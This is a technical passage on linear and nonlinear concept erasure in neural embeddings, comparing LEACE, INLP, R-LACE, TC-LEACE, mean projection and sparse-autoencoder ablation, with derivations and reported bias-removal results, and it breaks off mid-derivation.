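Each of the four scores has the same average for both values of Z, as guardedness requires. Information about Z leaks through the nonlinear step of picking the largest score. *LEACE* acknowledges this in a footnote, noting that two stacked classifiers no longer form a linear predictor.

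Three outputs are enough to recover Z on these four points. If the scores are X₁ + X₂ − 1, 0 and −X₁ − X₂ − 1, the second score is the largest exactly when Z = −1. A sentiment classifier with positive, neutral and negative classes therefore has enough outputs to leak a binary concept completely.

Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any data that flat boundaries can divide into regions where Z has a single value. They also tested it on the biographies, using BERT embeddings and an eraser called RLACE, which finds its projection by training against a linear gender probe. Ordinary classifiers for 15 pairs of professions leaked little about gender on held-out texts. They then trained classifiers with more outputs solely to pass gender information to a second classifier. With 4 to 8 outputs, the two classifiers together recovered almost all of the gender information.

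This shows that leaking classifiers exist for real embeddings. It does not measure how much an ordinary classifier for all 28 professions would leak, because the multi-output classifiers in the test did not predict professions. Together, the two stacked classifiers amount to a small nonlinear network trained to find gender.

### New data

An eraser estimates the class means from a finite sample, so the direction it removes is slightly wrong for the wider population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of what this error leaves behind.

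Take whitened activations with d coordinates, and assume that each class has a variance of about one in every direction. Let δ be the true difference between the class means, and let δ̂ = δ + ξ be the estimate from n examples, a share p of which belong to class 1. Each coordinate of ξ is the error in a difference between two averages, so its variance is

$$\frac{1}{np} + \frac{1}{n(1-p)} = \frac{1}{np(1-p)}.$$

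The eraser removes the direction of δ̂. If Q is the projection onto everything perpendicular to δ̂, then Qδ̂ = 0, and the part of the true difference that survives is

$$Q\delta = Q(\hat\delta - \xi) = -Q\xi, \qquad \|Q\delta\|^2 \approx \frac{d-1}{np(1-p)}.$$

Only sampling error remains, spread over the other d − 1 directions. The strength of the original signal does not affect the size of this error, as long as the signal was large compared with it. The squared error is proportional to the number of coordinates and inversely proportional to the sample size.

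For normally distributed classes, a linear score pointing exactly along the residual would have an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2np(1-p)}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 coordinates and balanced classes, this gives 0.65 for an eraser fitted on 10,000 examples. For 255,710 examples, the size of the biographies' training split, it gives 0.53. Both figures are rough upper limits, because a real attacker must estimate the residual's direction from their own data and will usually miss it by some margin.

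Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness for finite datasets but leave exact bounds to future work. A data owner who knows in advance which embeddings to publish can avoid the problem by fitting the eraser on exactly those embeddings. Linear guardedness then holds on the published set, though its other limits still apply.

### Leakage within task groups

Even with unlimited data, a globally guarded concept can still be linearly recoverable among texts that share a task label. In the product example, suppose the task is to predict X₁. The second coordinate equals Z where X₁ = 1 and −Z where X₁ = −1. A linear probe fitted within either group therefore recovers Z perfectly, although one fitted on all the points does no better than a constant guess.

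*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when a concept and a task are associated, guarding the concept both across the dataset and within each task class destroys the linear task signal. Let Y be the task label and Z the concept, each with two values, and let π_z be the share of examples with Z = z that have Y = 1. The difference β = π₁ − π₀ measures the association between Y and Z and is zero exactly when they are independent.

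Suppose the edited activations X′ are linearly guarded within each task class. Every text with task label y then has the same expected activation, m_y, whatever its value of Z. Since each group is a mixture of the two task classes,

$$\mathbb{E}[X' \mid Z=z] = (1-\pi_z)\,m_0 + \pi_z\,m_1 = m_0 + \pi_z(m_1-m_0).$$

Subtracting the two group means gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X' \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[X' \mid Z=0] = \beta\,(m_1-m_0).$$

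Global guardedness requires the left-hand side to be zero. If β is not zero, m₁ must then equal m₀. Equal means are equivalent to guardedness, so no linear probe can recover the task either.

A made-up example shows what happens when an eraser keeps the task signal. Suppose a dataset contains nurses and surgeons, half the people are women, and 90% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A score of 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon reveals nothing about gender beyond the profession. Yet it averages 0.9 for women and 0.2 for men, so global guardedness forbids it. One way to equalise the averages is to add 0.7 to every man's score:

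| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Surgeons | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Group average | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Gender can now be read from the score within each profession. The score also separates the professions less well, because female nurses and male surgeons are only 0.3 apart. If the scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a random nurse scores higher than a random surgeon of the same gender 92% of the time. A female nurse scores higher than a male surgeon only 66% of the time, and these pairs make up 73% of all nurse–surgeon pairs. The AUROC for profession therefore falls from 0.92 to 0.74.

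The proof shows that an eraser cannot avoid the conflict by separating the professions by different amounts for women and men. SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance with the task, leaves linear leakage within at least one task class whenever the task and the concept are associated.

LEACE can leave such leakage even when gender and profession are not associated. It removes a single direction for a two-valued concept. But the difference between the average representations of women and men may point one way among nurses and another among surgeons. If both differences are nonzero and they are not parallel, removing one direction cannot eliminate both.

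### Erasing the concept within each task class

In the made-up dataset, profession alone predicts gender with an AUROC of 1/2 + β/2 = 0.85. A data owner who shares embeddings so that others can predict profession has accepted that they can also infer gender this well. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* argues that erasure should then target only what the embeddings reveal about gender beyond what profession already does.

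The paper's method, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), applies this idea. Let c_y be the covariance between the activations and Z among texts with task label y. With W again as the whitening matrix, TC-LEACE is

$$r_{\mathrm{TC}}(x) = x - W^{+}P_C\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big),$$

where P_C is the orthogonal projection onto the span of Wc₀ and Wc₁. It has the same form as LEACE but removes up to two directions, one for each task class.

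TC-LEACE is LEACE applied to a different concept. For each task class y, define a variable that equals Z minus its class average for texts in that class, and zero for all other texts. Its covariance with the activations is P(Y = y)c_y, so erasing both variables removes both within-class covariances. LEACE's optimality guarantee therefore applies to TC-LEACE, which makes the smallest mean squared edit of any affine map that guards the concept within each task class.

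Fitting the map requires texts labeled for both the task and Z, but the fitted map can be applied to new texts without labels. In the product example with X₁ as the task, both within-class covariances lie along the second coordinate. TC-LEACE sets that coordinate to zero, which removes Z completely and leaves the task intact.

When the task and the concept are associated, TC-LEACE gives up global guardedness. With ρ_y as the share of texts in task class y that have Z = 1, the remaining covariance is

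$$\mathrm{Cov}(X', Z) = (\rho_1-\rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X', Y).$$

Linear probes can therefore still predict gender from its correlation with profession. This suits sharing data for a known task, but not ensuring that a hiring score has the same average for women and men, which is the aim of global guardedness.

TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of labels, because the sampling error from the previous section now applies within each task class. In one hospital dataset the paper uses, the rarest combination had only about 100 examples for fitting in 768 dimensions, so the guarantee provides little assurance for new patients in that class. TC-LEACE is still a linear method, so it offers no guarantee against nonlinear probes within a task class.

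### Nonlinear erasure and its limits

In the product example, one could add X₁X₂ as a third coordinate and erase Z from the enlarged activations. Kernel methods generalise this by linearly erasing the concept from a large set of nonlinear functions of the activations. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that such an eraser can stop the kind of nonlinear probe it targets, but that the protection did not transfer to other kinds. They describe exhaustive nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

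A variant of the product example shows why protection against one class of probes may not extend to another. Let X₁, X₂ and Z be independent random signs, and let X₃ = X₁X₂Z. No single coordinate or product of two coordinates covaries with Z, but the product of all three equals Z. An eraser that guards against every quadratic probe would therefore leave these activations unchanged. With k coordinates, the concept could be stored in the product of any subset, and each added coordinate doubles the number of subsets.

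*LEACE* closes with the conjecture that no tractable method can stop nonlinear adversaries in general without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. Replacing every activation with the same vector stops all adversaries, but it also destroys all other information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. This fits their method, since the LEACE edit for a two-valued label is proportional to the output of the best linear probe.

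Their argument for the conjecture comes from cryptography. In the worst case, the activations could contain Z in encrypted form. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, nobody could feasibly decode it, so an eraser could not identify what to remove. If a known algorithm generated the data, one could instead cut the causal links between the concept and the activations.

This argument gives a reason for doubt but doesn't prove the point. If nobody can feasibly decode Z, no feasible probe can recover it, so an eraser that only has to stop such probes doesn't need to remove anything. The argument is stronger if an adversary has the decryption key, or if the goal is full statistical independence between the activations and the concept.

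Full independence has limits of its own, even for an eraser with unlimited computing power. Chowdhury and colleagues studied them in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025). One simple limit follows from the standard rules of information. If X′ is independent of Z, then

$$I(X';Y) \le I(X';Y,Z) = I(X';Y\mid Z) \le H(Y\mid Z),$$

where I is mutual information and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the task that remains once we know the concept. Among the made-up nurses and surgeons, profession has 0.99 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.60 remain once gender is known. No perfectly erased representation could therefore contain more than 0.60 bits about profession.

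The conflict between global and within-class protection also remains when X′ is independent of the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that if the task and the concept are associated, no score computed from such an X′ can be both informative about the task and independent of the concept within each task class. The proof repeats the earlier argument, replacing the mean activations with averages of arbitrary bounded functions of the score.

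Even when the task label and Z are not associated, a representation that is fully independent of Z can reveal Z within task classes. In the two-coordinate product example, X₂ alone is independent of Z, but anyone who also knows the task label X₁ can multiply the two and recover Z exactly.

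## Why iterative nullspace projection removes too many dimensions

Removing one direction, the difference between the class means, is enough to guard a two-valued concept against linear probes. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) often removes dozens or hundreds because each round removes the direction its probe uses, and the best probe usually doesn't point along that difference.

### The algorithm

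Each round of INLP trains a linear probe on the current activations and projects them orthogonally onto its nullspace. For a two-valued label, let w₁, …, wₙ be the weight vectors of the probes. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that these vectors are perpendicular to one another, so the rounds combine into a single orthogonal projection:

$$P = I - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i w_i^{\top}}{\|w_i\|^2}.$$

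With more than two classes, the probe has a weight vector for each class, and a round removes all of them.

In principle the loop runs until new probes fail, but the researchers fixed the number of rounds in their experiments beforehand, at 35 for the GloVe word embeddings and 100 to 300 for the biographies.

"Null It Out" justifies the orthogonal projection as the least harmful way to remove what a given probe has captured. This is true of each probe alone, but it doesn't follow that a series of such projections is the least harmful way to guard the label against linear probes.

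### The original results

Ten rounds of INLP on the word embeddings lowered the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 54.4%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions, many of them too subtle for a person to think of.

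For the biographies, they measured profession accuracy and the gap between men and women. The gap for a profession is the difference between the share of its men and the share of its women whom the classifier labels correctly. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps over all 28 professions.

| Representation | INLP rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
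| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The gap shrank by 39% to 52%, but profession accuracy fell by more than five points for FastText and BERT.

The loss was larger in a test with tweets, where the task was to predict sentiment and the concept to erase was whether the writer used African American English. INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 0.76 to 0.75 when writers using African American English wrote half of the positive tweets, and from 0.84 to 0.67 when they wrote 80% of them. Erasing a concept always removes some task information when the concept and the task are associated, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss INLP could have avoided.

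### The probe's direction and the mean difference

Let δ be the difference between the class means. The best least-squares probe for a two-valued label has weights proportional to

$$w = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,\delta.$$

The inverse covariance appears because a good probe also uses coordinates unrelated to the concept. If such a coordinate is correlated with an informative one, the probe can subtract it to cancel noise. INLP then removes the unrelated coordinate as part of the probe's direction.

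Guardedness requires Pδ = 0. Projecting out w leaves

$$P\delta = \delta - \frac{w^{\top}\delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which is zero only if w and δ are parallel. This happens when δ lies along a principal axis of the activations (or when they vary equally in all directions). Otherwise part of the mean difference survives, and a new probe can find it.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves in Proposition 4.1 that, for linear regression with squared error, INLP does not find the smallest set of directions whose removal maximizes the loss. The proof compares the first INLP direction, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, with the optimal one, Xᵀy, where X is the matrix of inputs and y the vector of labels. The paper also proves that INLP is optimal for a family of objectives that includes partial least squares. The partial least squares predictor is the unit-length direction with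 the greatest covariance with the label. Its formula has no inverse covariance, so it is also the direction to remove.

The excess can be extreme. Suppose that every round fits an unregularised least-squares probe and that the loop runs until the class means are exactly equal. The second probe solves the same regression in the subspace that remains, so Σ_XX w₂ − δ must be a multiple of w₁. This makes w₂ a combination of Σ_XX⁻¹δ and Σ_XX⁻²δ. By the same argument, the first k probes span

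$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta,\;\; \Sigma_{XX}^{-2}\delta,\;\; \dots,\;\; \Sigma_{XX}^{-k}\delta.$$

The loop ends only when this span contains δ. If the activations have a different variance along every principal axis, and δ has some component along each axis, this takes as many rounds as there are dimensions and leaves nothing of the activations. In practice, researchers stop much earlier, once the remaining difference is too small for a probe to use. A strong penalty on the probe's weights also helps, because it brings the probe's direction closer to δ.

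Whitening the activations first avoids the problem. The variance is then equal in every direction, so the first least-squares probe points along the mean difference and one round of INLP is enough. Undoing the whitening afterwards gives exactly the LEACE map.

### The four-point example under INLP

In the four-point example, X₁ and Z are independent random signs and X₂ = X₁ + Z. The label Z equals X₂ − X₁, so the best probe has weights (−1, 1). The weight on X₁ serves only to cancel the copy of X₁ inside X₂. The class means differ only in the second coordinate, so the direction to remove is (0, 1).

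Projecting out (−1, 1) replaces both coordinates with their average, X₁ + Z/2.

| Z | Original point | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |

The first round moves the points by a mean squared distance of only 0.5, but it doesn't guard the label. Afterward, the rule "Z = +1 if the first coordinate is above 1" is right for three of the four points. The first coordinate was unrelated to Z before the projection but now covaries with it.

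A second round has to remove the only dimension left, which sends every point to the origin. The total distortion is 3, compared with 1 for LEACE. This round erases X₁ along with Z, although the sign of either coordinate still revealed X₁ after the first round.

The example also shows a weakness in judging the loop by a probe's accuracy. By symmetry, a logistic probe trained after round 1 puts its boundary at zero and gets only two of the four points right. That is no better than guessing, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would stop. Yet the probe's loss is lower than a constant prediction's, because the class means still differ.

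### Dimensions removed from BERT

*LEACE* reports how many dimensions INLP removed from the activations of a version of BERT whose layers have 768 coordinates. The concept was part of speech, with 18 classes such as noun and verb. Each round of INLP removed 18 directions, so 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of the space. A probe could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

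LEACE removes 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes. A single round of INLP already removes more than that.

### Damage to task features

INLP may remove dimensions that hold information a task needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study this in a setting that should favour the probe, where some coordinates of the activation hold only concept features and the others hold only task features. The concept features alone separate the concept classes perfectly, so the probe does not need the task features.

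"Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection" proves that a probe may use task features even when it doesn't need them. A max-margin classifier, such as a support vector machine, has the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest points. If the task features also predict the concept for these points, tilting the boundary slightly so that the probe uses those features moves the boundary away from all of these points. The other points are farther away, so a small tilt doesn't bring the boundary too close to them. The tilted boundary has a larger margin, so training produces a probe that uses the task features.

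Projecting out a tilted direction mixes the two kinds of feature. In a made-up case, let the first coordinate represent profession and the second gender, and let the probe have weights (0.6, 0.8). The projection turns the first coordinate into

$$x_1' = 0.64\,x_1 - 0.48\,x_2.$$

Two people with the same profession score of 0.5 and gender scores of 2 and −2 have profession scores of −0.64 and 1.28 after the projection. A frozen classifier that uses the sign of the profession score gave them the same label before the projection but now gives them different labels because of gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing. Each further round shortens the activations, and enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

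Their experiments start from a "clean" classifier, trained only on examples that share one value of the concept, so it has no reason to use the concept. A good eraser should leave its predictions alone. They froze this classifier and applied INLP to its input on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |
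| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race |

They also varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed. On the synthetic text, task accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every degree of agreement, and it fell faster when the labels agreed more often. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance except when the labels were unrelated. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60% whenever the labels were related.

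Stopping INLP early caused a different problem, which was that it made a clean classifier depend on the concept. On the synthetic text with 80% agreement, task accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure.

LEACE would also cause some of this damage, because any method that achieves linear guardedness loses task information when the task and concept are associated. Kumar and colleagues have a different goal from guardedness: they want an eraser to remove features caused by the concept and keep task features that merely correlate with it. But guardedness doesn't explain a collapse to chance, because a single projection leaves some linear task signal for a retrained classifier as long as the association is imperfect.

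### Finding one direction by a game

R-LACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searches for a small subspace directly. It sets up a game between a predictor with weights θ and an adversary that chooses an orthogonal projection P. The projection may remove only k dimensions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\; \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^{\top} P x_n)\big).$$

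Here ℓ is the loss, and g⁻¹ turns a score into a prediction (for logistic regression, a probability). The predictor minimizes the loss and the adversary maximizes it. INLP instead fits the best predictor and projects out the directions it uses, without searching for the projection that would most increase the next predictor's loss.

For linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues solve the game exactly, and the solution is to remove the direction of covariance with the label. For classification, they found no exact solution. The search is hard because the set of projections is not convex, so they enlarge the set to include all weighted averages of projections. They then alternate gradient steps for the predictor and the adversary.

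The LEACE theorem later gave the missing solution for two-valued labels, which is to remove the direction of the difference between the two class means. The direction R-LACE searches for can therefore be calculated directly from those means.

On the GloVe embeddings, removing one dimension with R-LACE brought a linear gender classifier down to almost 50% accuracy, while INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. For the biographies, the R-LACE researchers reduced BERT's embeddings to 300 dimensions, erased gender and retrained the profession classifier. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

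| Eraser | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

The number of dimensions removed explains only part of the drop in task accuracy. Removing 100 dimensions lowered profession accuracy by 1.9 points with R-LACE and 7.2 points with INLP, so the directions INLP removed contained more information useful for predicting professions. However, on a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, 100 rounds of INLP lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

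### A single projection along the means

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain the extra rounds geometrically. When the probe is a support vector machine that can separate the two classes, only the points nearest the other class determine its boundary. The bulk of each class can lie in quite different places without affecting the probe, and the next probe picks up that difference. Their alternative, mean projection, uses every point instead of only those near the boundary.

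The word-embedding experiments were repeated with mean projection and iterative nullspace projection (INLP). With male and female words, one mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to reach the same level. With neutral words as a third class, mean projection needed two directions and INLP needed 12 rounds.

To see what else had changed, they looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and INLP changed 43. For 22 given names, mean projection changed 24 of the 66 neighbours and INLP changed 56. Most of the names' new neighbours after INLP were not ordinary names.

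One of the original results seemed to favour INLP. After 35 rounds, distances between word vectors matched human similarity judgements better. The correlation on SimLex-999, a standard test, rose from 0.373 to 0.489, but only to 0.385 with mean projection. Perhaps the extra rounds had removed subtler traces of gender that distorted the distances.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by applying one mean projection and then 34 projections along random directions, favoring directions with more variance. Over 500 runs, the average correlation was 0.478, and INLP's result fell within the 95% interval. Random projections without any gender removal reached 0.447. Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing the number of dimensions. INLP's scores also rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could barely detect gender.

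A few outliers can pull a mean far from most of its class, which weakens mean projection. The paper also proposes Tukey medians, which are centre points with many data points on every side. Removing the direction between them guarantees that any linear classifier will make at least a certain number of mistakes, which making the means equal does not. But finding these medians takes too long in hundreds of dimensions, so the researchers recommend the mean in practice.

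### Reasons to keep many directions

Some uses of INLP may need to remove more than one direction. In the biography experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues also wanted to hide gender within each of the 28 professions, which may require removing up to 28 directions. The 300 rounds they ran on BERT are still far more than 28.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues ran the corresponding test with one mean projection per profession. On BERT, profession accuracy was about the same for both methods (75.2% for mean projection and 74.7% for INLP), but INLP reduced the gap between men and women by 64.3%, compared with 52.2% for mean projection. INLP's additional directions may have helped reduce the gap on BERT, although mean projection reduced it slightly more on FastText vectors.

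Other researchers want the directions themselves. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, use INLP to find how a language model represents a persona, such as an assistant that uses emoji or refuses to answer. They collect activations from mathematics problems with and without a persona instruction, then run INLP until a linear probe does no better than chance. The directions it removed form the persona subspace. They split an activation h into its part in this subspace and the rest, and scale the persona part by a factor β:

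$$\tilde h = h_{\text{content}} + \beta\, h_{\text{persona}}.$$

A β above 1 should strengthen the persona, and a β below 1 should weaken it.

For six personas, the subspaces had 18 to 23 dimensions in Llama3-8B-Instruct and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Malik and ElSherief argue that a persona has several layers and that a single direction would miss the finer ones. For example, a model averaged 9.5 emoji per answer with one direction of the emoji subspace and 13.5 with all of them.

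Their own measurements also fit the explanation that INLP approaches the mean difference in small steps. The first of the 22 emoji directions contained 58% of the squared length of the mean difference, and all 22 together contained 90%. Mean projection would remove all of it with one direction. Some of the 22 directions may therefore result from INLP's small steps rather than represent separate aspects of emoji use.

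The paper states that INLP can run for up to 150 rounds in a 4,096-dimensional space without losing information, but the appendix that makes this claim reports no test of it. Results from applying the subspaces to new datasets give indirect support. Answer-quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.006 to 0.038, compared with 0.034 to 0.167 for a method that adds a single mean-difference vector. The two methods differ in how they edit the activation as well as in the number of directions, so this comparison can't show that the extra directions are harmless. Removing 22 of 4,096 dimensions is a much smaller change than removing 360 of 768, though a few dimensions can hold a large share of the useful information.

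### More directions and nonlinear probes

Removing more directions could still be worthwhile if it hid the concept from nonlinear probes. Projecting activations further never adds information, and removing every dimension prevents any probe from recovering the concept.

The measurements on word embeddings don't show a clear benefit from removing more directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after a single mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP. This gap probably reflects how the networks were trained, rather than better protection from removing fewer directions. By the time linear probes fail, INLP has removed nearly all of the mean difference, so its output is close to the result of applying mean projection and then removing more directions. A network's first layer can do the extra removal itself,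 so the best network after mean projection should do at least about as well as the best one after INLP.

Results for R-LACE suggest instead that extra rounds of INLP can defeat some nonlinear probes. After R-LACE removed one dimension from the GloVe embeddings, both a small network and a support vector machine with a radial kernel recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, the same kind of support vector machine did no better than chance. But networks reached 81.6% accuracy after one method that removed a single direction and more than 90% after another, so differences between the experiments are as large as the effect in question.

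In the persona study, nonlinear probes on Llama still identified the persona with 63% to 79% accuracy (chance was 50%) after INLP had removed 18 to 23 directions. Linear probes were close to chance on the same activations. Malik and ElSherief report these figures only for the full subspaces, so we can't tell whether the nonlinear probes became less accurate as INLP removed more directions.

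## Why ablating sparse features carries no erasure guarantee

INLP fits a new linear classifier for the concept after each projection, so a later round can remove what an earlier one missed. In sparse feature ablation, a researcher picks latents that seem to represent a concept such as gender and subtracts their contributions from the activation, without repeating the search. The LEACE theorem gives the condition under which this would prevent linear probes from detecting gender, but nothing in the training of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes that condition hold.

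### What remains after ablation

Ablating a set S of latents applies the map

$$r(x) = x - \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j.$$

Ablating a sparse feature isn't an affine map, because the latent's strength f_j(x) stays at zero until a weighted sum of the coordinates of x passes a threshold. *LEACE* derives its condition on the matrix P and its formula for the smallest edit only for affine maps, so neither applies to ablation.

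However, the equivalence between linear guardedness and zero cross-covariance holds for any random vector with a finite mean, so we can apply it to the ablated activations. The condition that follows is a short derivation from the LEACE theorem, not a published result about SAEs. Replacing x by its SAE decomposition gives

$$r(x) = b + \sum_{j \notin S} f_j(x)\, d_j + e(x).$$

The bias b is constant and covaries with nothing, so for a two-valued label

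$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z) = \sum_{j \notin S} d_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_j(X), Z) + \mathrm{Cov}(e(X), Z).$$

The ablated activations are linearly guarded exactly when the right-hand side is zero. The first term is the leak through the remaining latents, and the second is the leak through the reconstruction error. Setting latents to their average strength instead of zero only adds a constant, so the cross-covariance is the same either way.

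We can also write the condition in terms of the latents that were ablated:

$$\sum_{j \in S} d_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_j(X), Z) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z).$$

If S contains a single latent, erasure requires the latent's decoder direction to be parallel to the difference between the class means, and its average activation to differ between the classes by exactly the length of that difference. In a model with 768 coordinates, these conditions amount to 768 equations. SAE training doesn't use the concept label, so the equations could hold only by coincidence. Even ablating the whole dictionary would leave the SAE's error term.

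The affine theorem does cover a variant of ablation that projects the chosen decoder directions out of every activation, whether or not the latents fire. This variant guards the label if and only if the mean difference lies in the span of those directions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a related eraser for image embeddings, which makes each embedding orthogonal to the vectors of the erased concepts while keeping its projections onto the others. Whether this guards the label still depends on how well the chosen vectors cover the mean difference.

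### Splitting and absorption

The first leak would be small if each concept had one latent that fired whenever the concept was present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this with the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to label correctly. They compared linear probes with the latents of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. No SAE's latents matched the probes. The sparsest SAEs tended to have latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases.

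One reason ablating a latent may not erase a concept is feature splitting, where several latents share the concept. In one SAE, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Splitting is manageable because researchers can easily recognise both latents and ablate them together.

Feature absorption, which is harder to spot, arises when one feature implies another, as "actress" implies "woman". Suppose the two features lie along perpendicular directions and each has strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature represents an actress with two active latents whose strengths total 2. A single latent pointing along the diagonal gives an equally good reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours a "woman" latent that does not activate on actresses and an "actress"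 latent that also contains the "woman" direction. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a setup of this kind. They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorbed one when another occurred only alongside it.

In Gemma, too, one latent appeared to detect words starting with "S" but did not fire on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe for "S" as the "S" latent was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, but the ablation had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

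In a made-up example, the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents being an actress. Half the biographies describe women, and a tenth of the women are actresses. A "woman" latent fires on the other 90% of women, while an "actress" latent carries both directions for the actresses. If a researcher ablates the "woman" latent but keeps the "actress" latent because it looks like a profession, the gender direction remains in the representations of actresses.

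| Biography | Share of texts | Original | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 50% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Other woman | 45% | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Actress | 5% | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The gap between the average woman and the average man on the gender coordinate falls from 1 to 0.1. A new probe trained on that coordinate classifies all the men and all the actresses correctly, for an accuracy of 55%. That is close to chance, but the remaining gender information is concentrated in the few texts about actresses, whose gender can still be identified with certainty.

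In this example, even a dictionary without absorption would not achieve guardedness. Ablating a complete "woman" latent would move actresses to (0, 1), and a probe could still identify them as women from the second coordinate. A kept feature that occurs only among women reveals gender unless the other terms in the covariance cancel it. Absorption adds a different problem, because a frozen classifier that reads only the gender coordinate would still classify actresses as women.

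Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs that were sparser or had larger dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

Changing the dictionary's size therefore does not reliably solve this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also reports no simple relation between an SAE's size and how well its best single latent predicts a known feature. The relation varied with the dataset.

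Some concepts may have no suitable latent. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted a model's angular reconstruction error with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's validation tests for that property. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a concept has its own latent.

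### The reconstruction error

The second leak is the reconstruction error, all of which ablation leaves in place whichever latents someone chooses. The error is often a small share of the variance, but a small share can be enough to reveal a concept. For example, two equally common classes might be normally distributed over 768 coordinates, with a variance of one per coordinate within each class and means two standard deviations apart along a single direction. A linear probe could then identify the class with 84% accuracy, even though the difference between the means accounts for only about 0.13% of the total variance. An error containing 1% of the variance could include that whole difference.

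Training does offer some protection here. If the decoder directions and the bias minimize the squared error for the given strengths, the error is uncorrelated with every latent's strength. Now split the label into its best linear prediction from those strengths and a remainder u. Only the remainder can covary with the error:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e, Z) = \mathrm{Cov}(e, u).$$

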